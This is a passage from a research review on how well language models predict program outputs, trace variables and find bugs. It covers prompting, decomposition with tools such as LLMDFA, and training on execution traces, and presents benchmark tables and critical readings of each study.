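Before training, many assertions were either false or trivial, such as `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of every list. Training made the assertions far better at catching bugs, but even the largest model's assertions still failed on correct code about a fifth of the time. A failed assertion therefore doesn't always mean the program has a bug.

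Le-Anh and colleagues also compared SpecCoder with HoarePrompt at judging whether programs are correct:

| Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | HoarePrompt | SpecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.310 | 0.307 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.283 | 0.229 | 0.366 | 0.384 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.394 | 0.248 | 0.455 | 0.493 |

These are MCC scores again. The two methods score similarly, but SpecCoder used about a fiftieth as many tokens as HoarePrompt. It also had the advantage that the model was told which assertions had failed when the program ran. SpecCoder is therefore useful for testing and debugging, but the result doesn't show that writing assertions helps a model that can't run the code. Repair improved less. The 32-billion-parameter model fixed 28.3% of buggy programs on its first attempt with SpecCoder, compared with 26.1% without it.

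### Rewriting into simple statements

Instead of describing a dense statement, a user can replace it. In the four-pass example, `s += i++ * 2` becomes `t = i; i = i + 1; s = s + t * 2`, and `s -= ++i` becomes `i = i + 1; s = s - i`. Only the post-increment needs the temporary variable `t`, which keeps the old value of `i`. The third pass then looks like this:

| Statement | t | i | s |
|---|---|---|---|
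| Start of the pass | 0 | 2 | -2 |
| `t = i` | 2 | 2 | -2 |
| `i = i + 1` | 2 | 3 | -2 |
| `s = s + t * 2` | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Rewriting the statement correctly requires reading it correctly first. A model that confuses `i++` with `++i` would write `i = i + 1; s = s + i * 2`, trace that code correctly and still get the wrong answer. In their 2026 pilot, van de Wetering and colleagues found that models usually remove increments correctly, but where possible, it is better to check by running both versions on a few inputs than to rely on this.

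Compound assignments are easy to rewrite incorrectly. The statement `x *= a + b` multiplies `x` by the whole sum, so it means `x = x * (a + b)`. If `x` is 2, `a` is 3 and `b` is 4, the result is 14. Without the brackets, `x * a + b` gives 10. Likewise, `x -= a - b` means `x = x - (a - b)`.

In Python, `+=` also behaves differently for lists and numbers:

```
x = [1]
y = x
x += [2]
```

After the second line, `x` and `y` are two names for the same list. The `+=` changes that list in place, so both names now refer to [1, 2]. Replacing the last line with `x = x + [2]` creates a new list for `x` and leaves `y` as [1]. The difference matters whenever another part of the program uses the same list, such as when a function changes a list that its caller passed in. The two forms also accept different values. If `x` is a list, `x += (2,)` adds the 2, but `x = x + (2,)` raises a type error.

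### Indirect evidence on rewriting

The pilot by van de Wetering and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Dense increments did not lower accuracy there, so the pilot gave no sign that rewriting them would help, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the conditions of `if` and `while` statements with more complicated equivalents and asked 17 models for the program's output without a chain of thought. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points on average, so simplifying conditions probably brings little benefit, at least on short programs.

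Very small steps may even make code harder to follow. All five older models that Jiang and colleagues tested did worse on compiler-generated code than on the original C++, though this may be due more to the generated code's missing names and greater length than to its smaller steps.

There is some evidence for a looser kind of rewriting, in which the model puts the whole program into its own words before tracing it. Gao, Peng and Ren (2025), in *ReMind*, had five model settings predict the outputs of programs that the same five had written. Each did best on its own code. The researchers then asked each model to rewrite the others' programs first, for example by renaming variables, reordering independent statements or restructuring loops. The table gives the share of the others' programs for which a model got every test output right, on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer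 contest problems:

| Model | HumanEval, original → rewritten | LiveCodeBench, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.6% → 53.6% | 38.1% → 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.6% → 57.9% | 40.0% → 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.3% → 86.5% | 53.4% → 55.2% |
| o1, low effort | 83.6% → 86.5% | 54.3% → 55.9% |
| o1, high effort | 82.9% → 86.5% | 57.9% → 59.8% |

The gains are about 2 to 7 points. In the paper's averages, DeepSeek-V3 appears to do slightly worse on HumanEval after rewriting, but only because the average for the original code includes DeepSeek-V3's own programs, on which it scored much higher.

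Gao and colleagues conclude that models follow code more accurately in a familiar style. That fits the results, but rewriting also makes a model go through the program an extra time, which could help by itself. The researchers also note that the rewritten program doesn't always behave like the original. Since the rewrites changed many things at once, the results don't show whether splitting up dense statements alone would help.

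### False comments and hints

The main experiment in CodeCrash tests what happens when the text around the code is wrong. Lam and colleagues used 1,279 output questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench and made three kinds of additions, none of which affected the results. One was false comments about individual lines, such as a comment on a loop saying that it never runs. Another put similar false messages into `print` statements. The last was a plausible but wrong hint about what the program returns. This is the average share of each model's original accuracy that it lost:

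| Addition | Answering at once | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | 24% | 15% |
| False `print` messages | 24% | 20% |
| Wrong hints | 20% | 6% |

A chain of thought helped most against wrong hints, probably because a model that works through the code gets its own result to compare with the hint. It helped least against `print` messages, which the models often treated as descriptions of the code in their reasoning. In a separate test on Qwen models, accuracy fell further as the number of false comments increased.

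The 17 models in the table are from 2024 and early 2025. Lam and colleagues also tested three early reasoning models, one of them at two effort levels. These are their scores on the LiveCodeBench questions:

| Model | Clean code | False comments | Wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 94.4% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
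| QwQ 32B | 99.0% | 94.4% | 97.9% |

More reasoning made o3-mini less affected by false comments but more affected by wrong hints. The hints hardly affected DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, but both models used more than twice as many tokens. On 4 of the 479 questions, QwQ got stuck and wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these, it worked out the correct output early, then kept questioning it because of the hint and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

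Telling a model to ignore comments doesn't reliably stop false ones from misleading it. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, the instruction raised its accuracy on code with false comments only from 45.7% to 45.9%, while its accuracy on clean code was 64.5%. DeepSeek-V3 with a chain of thought improved more, from 70.2% to 82.1%, but still scored ten points lower than on clean code. Deleting doubtful comments before asking is safer, because comments don't affect what a program does. A user can't delete `print` statements as freely, because they may produce part of the program's output.

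If a model annotates a loop wrongly and then relies on its annotation, the annotation may mislead it just as a false comment would. Comments about what code is meant to do are also risky in a search for bugs. In the product function, the comment "keep the largest product so far" above the misplaced line would match the programmer's intention but not what the program does.

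## Does splitting the analysis into smaller questions help?

Splitting an analysis into smaller questions probably helps, but it is hard to say how much. The methods with the largest gains also use ordinary software to do part of the work or to check the model's answers, and no published experiment cleanly separates the effect of splitting from the effect of the software. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models.

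### From one run to all runs

Two prompting methods introduced this idea in 2022. In least-to-most prompting, the model lists simpler subproblems and solves them in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next one. Decomposed Prompting gives each kind of subproblem its own handler, which can be another prompt or an ordinary program. In the four-pass example, least-to-most prompting would have the model work out `i`, then the branches, then the amounts added to `s`. Decomposed Prompting could use a calculator for the final sum.

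Those questions concern a single run. Static analysis covers what can happen in any run, which matters more in a search for bugs, and it often has to work out which paths through the code are possible. In the four-pass example, the control-flow graph has two branches on each pass, so it allows 2⁴ = 16 paths. Only one of them can happen, because `i` starts at 0 and goes up by one on each pass, so the branches must alternate. An analysis that ignores the conditions has to allow for all 16.

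Another common question is which statements a value can depend on. A statement has a control dependence on a condition that decides whether it runs, and a data dependence on an earlier statement whose result it uses. According to *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (2024), code models identified control dependences much better than data dependences, perhaps because words such as `if` mark control dependences clearly in the code. One model, MagicCoder, found no data dependences in a Java snippet that had some.

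### Hints for program slices

A program slice requires both kinds of dependence. In their 2024 study of 100 Java programs, Shahandashti and colleagues compared three prompts. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Prompt | Static: dependencies found | Static: slices exactly right | Dynamic: dependencies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30.9% | 0% | 59.7% |
| One worked example | 54.1% | 4.0% | 41.8% |
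| Worked example with reasoning steps | 60.8% | 7.3% | 58.6% |

The "dependencies found" measure doesn't penalise extra lines, so exact matches better show how usable the slices were. No prompt produced an exactly correct dynamic slice. The worked example helped greatly with static slices but hurt with dynamic ones.

The researchers then read the 92 imperfect static slices from GPT-4o's best run. The commonest cause of failure, in 39 cases, was complex control flow, such as nested loops and conditions. The commonest place was a variable declaration or assignment, in 78 cases, though that may simply be because slices contain so many of them. This is one of their examples, rewritten with new variable names:

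```
if (need > spare) {
    extra = extra + (need - spare);
    spare = need;
} else if (need < spare) {
    spare = need;
}
```

A static slice for `spare` needs both conditions and both assignments to `spare` because either branch may run. A model that follows only the first branch will leave out half of the slice.

Some of the labels may be wrong. In another example, a loop adds half of each number to `sum` and puts the number's negative into `queue`. The researchers say that a slice for `queue` should include the line that updates `sum`, but no value in the fragment passes from `sum` to `queue`. The line belongs in the slice only if code outside the fragment makes `queue` depend on `sum`.

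Shahandashti and colleagues used the list of failures to write a new worked example with complex control flow and assignments. This example raised GPT-4o's static score by about 4 points and the other models' scores by 2.5 to 6.4. They then told GPT-4o what had gone wrong in each failed slice and where, and asked it to try again. That gained 3.9 points, which is little for such specific help, and the method requires a person who already knows the mistake. They tested both prompts on the programs that had produced the list, so the gains may be smaller on new code. Neither prompt splits slicing into separate questions, so these results are only indirect evidence about decomposition.

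### How LLMDFA follows a value

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMDFA*, did split the analysis. Their method looks for bugs in which a dangerous value reaches a place where it does harm. The value starts at a "source" and ends at a "sink". For division by zero, the sources are values that may be zero and the sinks are divisors. This is a simplified version of their example:

```
foo(a, b):
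    if (abs(b) > 1) print(a / b)
    return b

main:
    x = number from the user
    y = x * x + 1
    print(x / y)
    z = x
    y = foo(y, z)
    print(x / y)
```

If the user enters 0, only the last division fails. The first divides by 1. Then `foo` receives 0 as `b`, skips its own division because `abs(0)` is not greater than 1, and returns 0, which becomes the last divisor.

LLMDFA first has the model write a script to find the sources and sinks, rather than pick them out itself. The script searches the program's syntax tree, a structured form of the code that a parser produces. The system runs the script on small examples and returns any mistakes to the model until the script gets every example right. The same script then works for all programs with that type of bug.

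Next, the model follows values within one function at a time, much as HoarePrompt describes the state one block at a time. Each prompt includes worked examples and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether `z` in the call to `foo` has the same value as the original `x`. Here the model should find that `x` reaches the second argument of `foo`, that `b` reaches both a divisor and the return value, and that the return value becomes the last divisor in `main`. Joining these facts gives two paths along which a zero might reach a divisor.

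Finally, LLMDFA checks whether each path is possible. The model translates the path's conditions into a script for Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. The path to the division inside `foo` requires b = 0 and |b| > 1, which is impossible, so LLMDFA drops it and reports only the last division. GPT-3.5 on its own reported the safe division in `foo` as a bug.

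The solver's answer is reliable only if the model translates the conditions correctly. The model sometimes turned |b| > 1 into "b > 1 and b < -1" instead of "b > 1 or b < -1". No number satisfies the incorrect version, so the solver rejected the path above for the wrong reason, and it would also reject paths the program can take. In the tests on division by zero, GPT-3.5 translated the conditions correctly in about 79% of its scripts.

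### LLMDFA against a single prompt

Wang and colleagues tested the method with four models on a standard set of artificial Java programs containing 1,850 divisions by zero. Precision is the share of reported items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the method reports. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Model | Flow within functions | Path check | Bugs overall |
|---|---|---|---|
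| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0%, 97.6% | 81.6%, 99.2% | 73.8%, 92.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.3%, 98.4% | 89.8%, 100% | 81.4%, 95.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 83.6%, 82.5% | 79.8%, 93.7% | 66.6%, 74.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89.3%, 92.4% | 85.7%, 94.5% | 76.9%, 82.7% |

The scripts found every source and sink without a false alarm, so all the errors came from the later phases. Those errors compound across phases: GPT-3.5's precision in the two phases multiplies to 0.910 × 0.816 ≈ 0.74, almost exactly its overall precision. Splitting a task into steps therefore helps only if each step is much more reliable than doing the whole task at once. On two kinds of security bug, where the path check mattered less, overall precision was 100% for all four models and recall ranged from 78% to 99%.

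For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 each whole program in a single prompt, with worked examples and step-by-step explanations. They measured both methods by F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which combines precision P and recall R. Averaged over the three kinds of bug, LLMDFA scored 0.89 and the single prompt scored about 0.53.

They also compared the methods on Android malware, where the task was to find 80 known paths from a source to a sink:

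| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLMDFA with GPT-3.5 | 75.4% | 61.3% |
| Single prompt with GPT-3.5 | 43.5% | 25.0% |
| CodeFuseQuery, a conventional analyser | 72.9% | 43.8% |

Much of LLMDFA's advantage on these apps probably comes from the parser rather than the smaller questions. The single prompt failed mainly because GPT-3.5 misidentified sources and sinks, which LLMDFA identifies with a script.

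The researchers removed one part of the method at a time and tested the rest on the artificial programs. When the model picked out sources and sinks itself, it raised many more false alarms. Removing the worked examples from the questions about single functions raised GPT-3.5's precision on division by zero from 73.7% to 86.8%, but the method then missed far more bugs. Removing the solver made little difference for the security bugs, because those programs had no impossible paths that looked like bugs.

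All of these versions still split the analysis into phases. The researchers didn't test the smaller questions without outside tools, or the single prompt with a correct list of sources and sinks. Either test would have shown more directly how much the splitting itself helps.

A smaller question can still be too hard. In one malware app, LLMDFA missed a leak of text-message data because it couldn't follow a value through a function with a `while` loop and exception handling. In another, it linked a value set in one branch of a long function to a variable used in a different branch, although only one of the two branches could run. Models also make both kinds of mistake when they follow a single run of a program.

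### Executing an analysis written as pseudo-code

In LLMDFA, people choose the phases, but the model decides how to answer each question. *E&V* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) specifies the procedure in more detail, using pseudo-code, which looks like a program but is meant for a reader. GPT-4 is told to execute the pseudo-code step by step on the code under analysis.

The task was to find which function was to blame for a crash in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by tracing a faulty value backwards. Under one rule in the pseudo-code, if the variable is a parameter of the current function, GPT-4 must print that category, the variable's name in the calling function, the line with the call, and the caller's name. The system then retrieves the caller's code and continues the trace there.

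In one crash, the function `trylock_buffer` tried to use a null pointer, `bh`. `alloc_branch` had got the pointer from a function call and passed it to `lock_buffer`, which passed it to `trylock_buffer`. The pseudo-code stops tracing a value back when it reaches the result of a function call, so it identifies `alloc_branch` as the source of the bug, which is where the kernel's developers fixed it.

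Ordinary software checks each answer before the next step. The answer must use one of the allowed categories and contain every required item. The items must also agree with the code and the crash report. For example, the quoted line must exist and contain the named variable. If an answer fails, GPT-4 repeats the step with more randomness, up to ten times.

On 170 kernel bugs, the checks and retries raised accuracy from 28.2% to 81.2%. Of the 139 rejected answers in the cases they rescued, 85 were inconsistent, 32 were incomplete, and 22 used an unknown category. An incomplete answer or unknown category can leave the system without the information it needs to continue, so the low accuracy without checks and retries is partly due to badly formed answers rather than bad analysis.

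The 81.2% also relies on a loose definition of a correct answer. Hao and colleagues accepted an answer if the fix was in the blamed function, in a function it calls directly, or in a related one, such as another function in the same file. The blamed function itself contained the fix in only 64 of the 170 cases, or 38%. The looser definition makes sense if the aim is to send the bug to the right developer.

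The study doesn't compare pseudo-code with an ordinary prompt, so the gain is evidence for checking and retrying, not for the pseudo-code. The checks and retries accounted for 46% of all tokens, which raised token use by about 85%. Some of these checks would be easy to apply to an ordinary trace. For example, a short script can confirm that every line a model quotes is in the program, although a trace can pass that check and still contain wrong values.

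### Planning a route to predict coverage

Smaller questions can also guide a model through a single run of a program. *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution* (2023) has models predict which lines of a method run during a given test. CodePilot, a prompting method for this task, gives the model a worked plan that treats different types of statement differently. *Fuzzwise* (2025) uses CodePilot to estimate coverage while generating test inputs.

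For the four-pass example, such a plan could have the model compare `i` with 4 at the `while`, choose a branch at the `if`, and update the program state at each assignment. The model would answer one small question at each branch point in the control-flow graph, and the lines on the resulting path would be the predicted coverage.

*Cerberus* (2025) describes a prompt that has the model report coverage and any runtime errors, such as a division by zero, with a step-by-step reason for each. This prompt is similar to the exception instruction that Spiess and colleagues tested, so it needs the same check for false alarms on working code.

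*CodeFlow* (2024) builds the control-flow graph into a trained model instead. If the predicted path stops before reaching an exit, CodeFlow treats the stopping point as the location of an error. It detected runtime errors with 97.5% accuracy, but because the model was trained for the task, this result doesn't show that a planning prompt would do as well.

### Static analysis with newer models

There is much less evidence on newer models, and the published tests probably understate what they can do. Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini to list which functions call which and how values flow between statements. They scored each answer from 0 (no overlap with an analysis tool's output) to 1 (a perfect match). For Java, with a worked example in the prompt, the models scored 0.12 and 0.19 on calls and about 0.05 on data flow.

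Adding "Let's think step by step" changed little, but the same prompts also told the models to answer without any explanation, so a model without a reasoning mode would have nowhere to write out the steps.

The reference answers also differ from what the code appears to show. In one example, the function `prepareCell` visibly calls `prepareRow`, but Su and McMillan counted GPT-4o mini's listing of that call as an error because the tool's answer omitted it. When they trained CodeLlama, an older open model, on the tool's output, it scored 0.91 on Java calls and 0.54 on data flow. Some of that improvement may come from learning which items the tool reports.

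Su and McMillan didn't test reasoning models. They cite a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues, which found that more advanced models still struggle with tasks that need a deeper understanding of what code does.

GPT-5 appears as a comparison in work by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLICEFORMER*, who trained a small model to write program slices. These are the percentages of static slices that were exactly right:

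| Method | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, instructions only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, chain of thought | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| CodeT5+, trained on slices | 87.2% | 77.2% |
| SliceFormer | 92.2% | 83.2% |

CodeT5+ has only 0.77 billion parameters, so the gap shows how much training on the task can matter, though it doesn't show that GPT-5 can't follow dependencies. The trained models had tens of thousands of example slices from the same tools that produced the correct answers, so they could learn those tools' conventions. GPT-5 also averaged only 1.2 seconds per slice with the chain-of-thought prompt, which suggests it did little reasoning.

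Before ordinary training on slices, SliceFormer trains the model on data-flow tasks, such as reordering statements that don't depend on each other. It also constrains decoding when the model writes a slice, blocking every token that isn't in the original program and dropping a candidate slice if a new statement makes its structure less like the original program's.

Constrained decoding is also an outside tool, and its effect is easier to isolate. It raised exact matches on Java from 75.3% to 78.4% for a trained CodeLlama and from 80.6% to 83.1% for a trained Qwen3. The constraints stop a model from inventing code, but they don't identify which real lines belong in the slice. Shahandashti and colleagues had avoided invented code more simply by asking for line numbers, but GPT-4o still got only 7.3% of the static slices exactly right.

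## What do training and running the code change?

Training models on records of real code runs makes them much better at predicting outputs, and rewarding correct predictions improves them further. Running the code, when possible, is even more reliable. Few tests have directly checked whether a hand-written decomposition prompt still helps a model trained to reason. In those tests, the prompt helped in some cases, made little difference in others, and in one lowered the score by 20 percentage points.

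### Early training on traces

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, trained CodeExecutor, a small 12-layer model, to write out a program's trace. They needed millions of programs that run, so they took contest solutions and made small changes to them, such as replacing `<=` with `>` or reversing a loop. They trained the model first on single lines, then on tutorial snippets, and then on the contest programs.

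On new contest problems, CodeExecutor got 48.1% of outputs and 33.4% of whole traces right. Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, got 17.5% of outputs right. Two programmers checked 50 of CodeExecutor's traces line by line and found that the model handled 57 of 60 conditional statements and 21 of 25 loops correctly, but only 10 of 19 string operations.

These figures are consistent with the much lower score for whole traces. The traces averaged about 23 lines, and if a model gets each line right 95.3% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 23 right about 33% of the time.

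CodeExecutor is no longer current, but later work kept its idea. NExT, for example, used explanations based on real runs to improve code reasoning and repair, according to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*.

### What a training example looks like

Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM*, learned from examples that give a program's text followed by a record of one run. This is the function that the paper uses to show the format, with new names:

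```
def grow(start, passes):
    total = start
    for k in range(passes):
        total += total * k
    return total
```

For the call `grow(1, 3)`, the record starts with `start` = 1 and `passes` = 3. Each entry then gives the local variables and the line about to run, and values that haven't changed appear only as dots:

| Line about to run | Values that have changed |
|---|---|
| `total = start` | None |
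| `for k in range(passes)` | total = 1 |
| `total += total * k` | k = 0 |
| `for k in range(passes)` | None |
| `total += total * k` | k = 1 |
| `for k in range(passes)` | total = 2 |
| `total += total * k` | k = 2 |
| `for k in range(passes)` | total = 6 |
| `return total` | None |

The model learns to predict both columns, so it has to determine which line runs next and keep track of `total` across passes. The record omits global variables and effects outside the program, such as a change to a file.

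*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports what happened when Meta trained 8-billion-parameter models with and without these traces. The traces raised output prediction on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in software projects, the score after further training was 18.4% with traces and 18.6% without. One likely reason the traces didn't help with repairs is that a model fixing a bug can usually run the tests, so predicting their results matters less.

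### What trace training leaves unsolved

Rahmani examined the mistakes the full 32-billion-parameter model made when it answered by writing traces. It got 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs right. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

Rahmani tested nested function calls without loops or branches to separate the effect of data type from that of program structure. The model got every example right with numbers, lists and other non-string data, even with five nested calls. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for two nested calls to 25% for five. Rahmani attributes this drop to how models divide text into tokens. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't occur in the tokenized form of "a-.-.b", so the model may fail to find the separator there.

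The model made a different mistake on long programs. In another test, every line rearranged the values of several variables, and the model's accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 lines. In most failures, the model had copied the next line incorrectly, for example writing `a, b, c = c, a, b` where the program had `a, b, c = b, a, c`. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model got the final state right for 90% of 128-line programs. For a program with no loops or branches, a short script could catch this kind of mistake by comparing the lines in the trace with those in the program, without running the code.

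Rahmani also rewrote the programs the model had failed, which comes close to testing whether splitting dense statements helps. The rewrites split nested expressions and replaced some string methods with loops over single characters. The model then got about 43 of the 120 CRUXEval failures right, which raised accuracy by 5.4 points. On HumanEval, accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Because Rahmani rewrote only failed programs, the scores could not fall, and the results don't separate the effects of the two kinds of rewrite. The character loops also made traces longer, sometimes too long to finish.

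### Models that simulate their own programs

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) used explanations in ordinary language instead of strict records. They had a model write the explanations from real traces and kept the roughly 80 million that ended with the correct output. These explanations can summarise repetitive steps. One, for example, works through two passes of a loop and then covers the last three together.

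The filter checks only the output, so wrong steps can get through. The same example describes a running value as "incrementally adding 1" when the value stays at 1 throughout.

After this training, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and gets a reward for each correct one. The table compares models trained with and without the explanations:

| Model | Test | Without explanations | With explanations |
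|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | CRUXEval, before reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRUXEval, before reinforcement learning | 48.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two sets of contest programs, after it | 57.1%, 45.9% | 66.4%, 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two sets of contest programs, after it | 75.7%, 71.8% | 79.7%, 77.3% |

The explanations made less difference after reinforcement learning, though the tests also differ. For a model built on CWM's base version, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the contest programs from 30.3% and 38.4% to about 89% on both sets.

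Maimon and colleagues then used these predictions to improve the programs a model writes. The model writes a solution, predicts its output on each example test in a separate prompt, and compares the predictions with the expected outputs. It then submits or fixes the solution.

In one case, a program had to decide whether someone could produce a given text by pressing Backspace in place of some letters. The simulation predicted "NO" where the expected answer was "YES". This mismatch led the model to the bug, which was that the program didn't allow Backspace when there was nothing to delete.

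These are the percentages of problems that CWM-based models solved with one submission:

| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to solve problems, no simulation | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Trained to solve and simulate, with simulated tests | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| The same model with real test runs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Simulation gave about half the benefit of running the tests. On the CodeContests problems, the loop fixed 10.4% of solutions and broke 5.0%. The model still had trouble with heavy calculations, such as multiplying large numbers.

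### Rewarding the steps

A model rewarded only for the final output can earn the reward with a wrong trace. Qin and colleagues tried to prevent this with CodeThinker, which trains models to write block-by-block traces and compares the variables after each block with a real run. More complex blocks carry more weight, and blocks after the first mistake earn nothing:

reward for steps = 2 × (weight of the blocks before the first mistake) / (total weight)

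A correct output adds 2 more, but only if every block is right. If a function has three blocks with weights of 1, 2 and 1, and the model makes a mistake in the second, it earns 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, even if its output is right. A perfect trace with the right output earns 4.

These are average output-prediction scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three benchmarks:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Block-by-block prompt, no example | 62.1% |
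| Block-by-block prompt, one example | 66.4% |
| Free-form tracing prompt, one example | 70.4% |
| Trained on block-by-block traces | 72.7% |
| Also rewarded for final outputs only | 80.6% |
| Full CodeThinker | 82.6% |

Before training, the model was less accurate with the stricter format than with free-form tracing. Most of the later gain came from rewarding final outputs. Rewarding steps and using a new method to choose which attempts to continue added only two points in total.

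After training with Qin and colleagues' reward, the model got through an average of 55% of a program's blocks before its first mistake, up from 15%. At most 55% of its traces can therefore have been right throughout, although it got about 83% of outputs right. Some of the mistakes may only be blocks divided differently from the reference, but these measurements don't support Qin and colleagues' claim that their reward can completely solve the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning.

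A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 92.1%, compared with 75.0% for CWM. This probably understates CWM's ability, because it scored 79.7% on CRUXEval in this study but 94.3% in Meta's own test with reasoning on. As with CWM's traces, better prediction barely helped with other coding work. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on code-writing tests rose by only 0.1 points.

Training also doesn't remove the need to write out steps. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), the strongest earlier method in Qin and colleagues' comparison, a version trained to answer immediately did worse than the untrained model.

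### Adding a decomposition prompt to a reasoning model

Models already score 33 to 55 points higher with reasoning modes on the October 2026 benchmark, and giving one reasoning model an invariant had no clear effect. In the *CoRE* tests, a chain-of-thought prompt changed o3's output score from 84% to 82%. In the other available tests, models write programs, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models predict what programs do.

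The largest harm came from the loop of solving, simulating and fixing. Maimon and colleagues gave it to two reasoning models that hadn't trained with it:

| Model | CodeContests, ordinary → loop | LiveCodeBench, ordinary → loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 44.7% → 34.1% | 58.6% → 38.5% |
| CWM | 49.0% → 44.2% | 57.4% → 50.0% |

The models often predicted the outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback. With ten attempts per problem, the scores hardly changed, so the models could still solve most of the same problems, but less reliably. The same feedback loop helped a model trained to use it, which suggests that the instructions alone weren't enough.

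Milder prompts had mixed effects. Lee and Huang (2026), in *SolidCoder*, tested two models trained with reinforcement learning, using the provider's default settings. These are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt:

| Model | Problems | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | HumanEval (easy) | 69.5 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | CodeContests (medium) | 75.8 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
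| GPT-OSS-120B | APPS (hard) | 35.3 | 32.7 | 34.7 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | HumanEval (easy) | 88.4 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | CodeContests (medium) | 79.4 | 85.4 | 81.2 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | APPS (hard) | 37.3 | 34.7 | 37.3 |

The jump from 69.5% to 96.3% is suspicious because, with the plain prompt, GPT-OSS-120B did worse on the easiest problems than on the medium ones. Many of its plain-prompt answers may have been in the wrong format. Each model's loss on APPS is four problems out of 150, which could be chance.

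*Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026) tested 16 models on writing quantum-computing programs. A chain-of-thought prompt raised the average score only from 55.4% to 56.3%. The prompt tended to help models trained to reason and hurt the others. In one common error, the code used a variable that the model had introduced only in its written reasoning.

### Running the code

A model that can run code doesn't have to keep track of the values itself. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 40 kinds of algorithmic problem and found that almost all of code's advantage over reasoning in words came from running it in an interpreter. Having a model write a program and then running it scored 31.6 points higher than reasoning in words, but the gain was only 0.15 points when the model wrote the program and simulated the run itself.

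Some programs contain lines that an interpreter can't run. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses both Python and a language model to run them. Python tries each line and updates the program state. If a line fails, the model predicts the new state, and Python continues from there. For example, to count the fruit in a list of objects, Python runs the loop and the addition, while the model supplies the result of the undefined function `is_fruit`.

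The researchers tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, using a GPT-3.5 model from 2022:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55% |
| Chain of thought in words | 72% |
| Model simulates the code, final answer only | 57% |
| Model simulates the code, with intermediate states | 63% |
| Python only | 48% |
| Python, with the model filling in | 84% |

Python alone did badly because any program it couldn't run counted as a failure. These tasks start from questions in words, but the same method could help with incomplete code. The date function in CodeSense calls `ifd` without defining it, so the model could supply the divisions while Python did the other arithmetic. The model would still have to guess whether `ifd` rounds down, which turns -7 / 2 into -4, or drops the fraction, which gives -3. If it guessed wrong, Python would use the wrong result in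 the rest of the calculation.

SolidCoder uses real runs to check programs as a model writes them. It builds on CodeSIM, in which the model imagines runs to check its plan and look for bugs. In one example, a function should rotate the list [1, 2, 3] one place to the right, giving [3, 1, 2]. A faulty version passed the imagined run but returned [2, 3, 1] in a real one.

SolidCoder first asks the model which inputs might break a simple solution. After the model writes the program, the system generates tests, runs them, and keeps every failed test to use again after each fix. These are the percentages of problems solved, with CodeSIM first:

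| Model | HumanEval | CodeContests | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1 → 95.7 | 72.7 → 77.0 | 23.3 → 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2 → 98.2 | 87.9 → 92.1 | 39.3 → 40.7 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 97.6 → 97.6 | 95.2 → 98.2 | 41.3 → 42.0 |

The gains are modest, and SolidCoder uses more tokens than CodeSIM. On CodeContests, it used about 50% more with GPT-4o and nearly three times as many with Grok. Lee and Huang didn't test CodeSIM with the same number of tokens, so extra computation may explain part of the improvement.

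They also removed one component at a time, using GPT-4o on CodeContests. Replacing real runs with imagined ones lowered the score by 7.9 points, or 13 of the 165 problems. Removing the question about difficult inputs lowered it by 23.7 points, so for this older model, asking that question before writing the program mattered more than running the program afterwards.

### When running isn't possible or isn't enough

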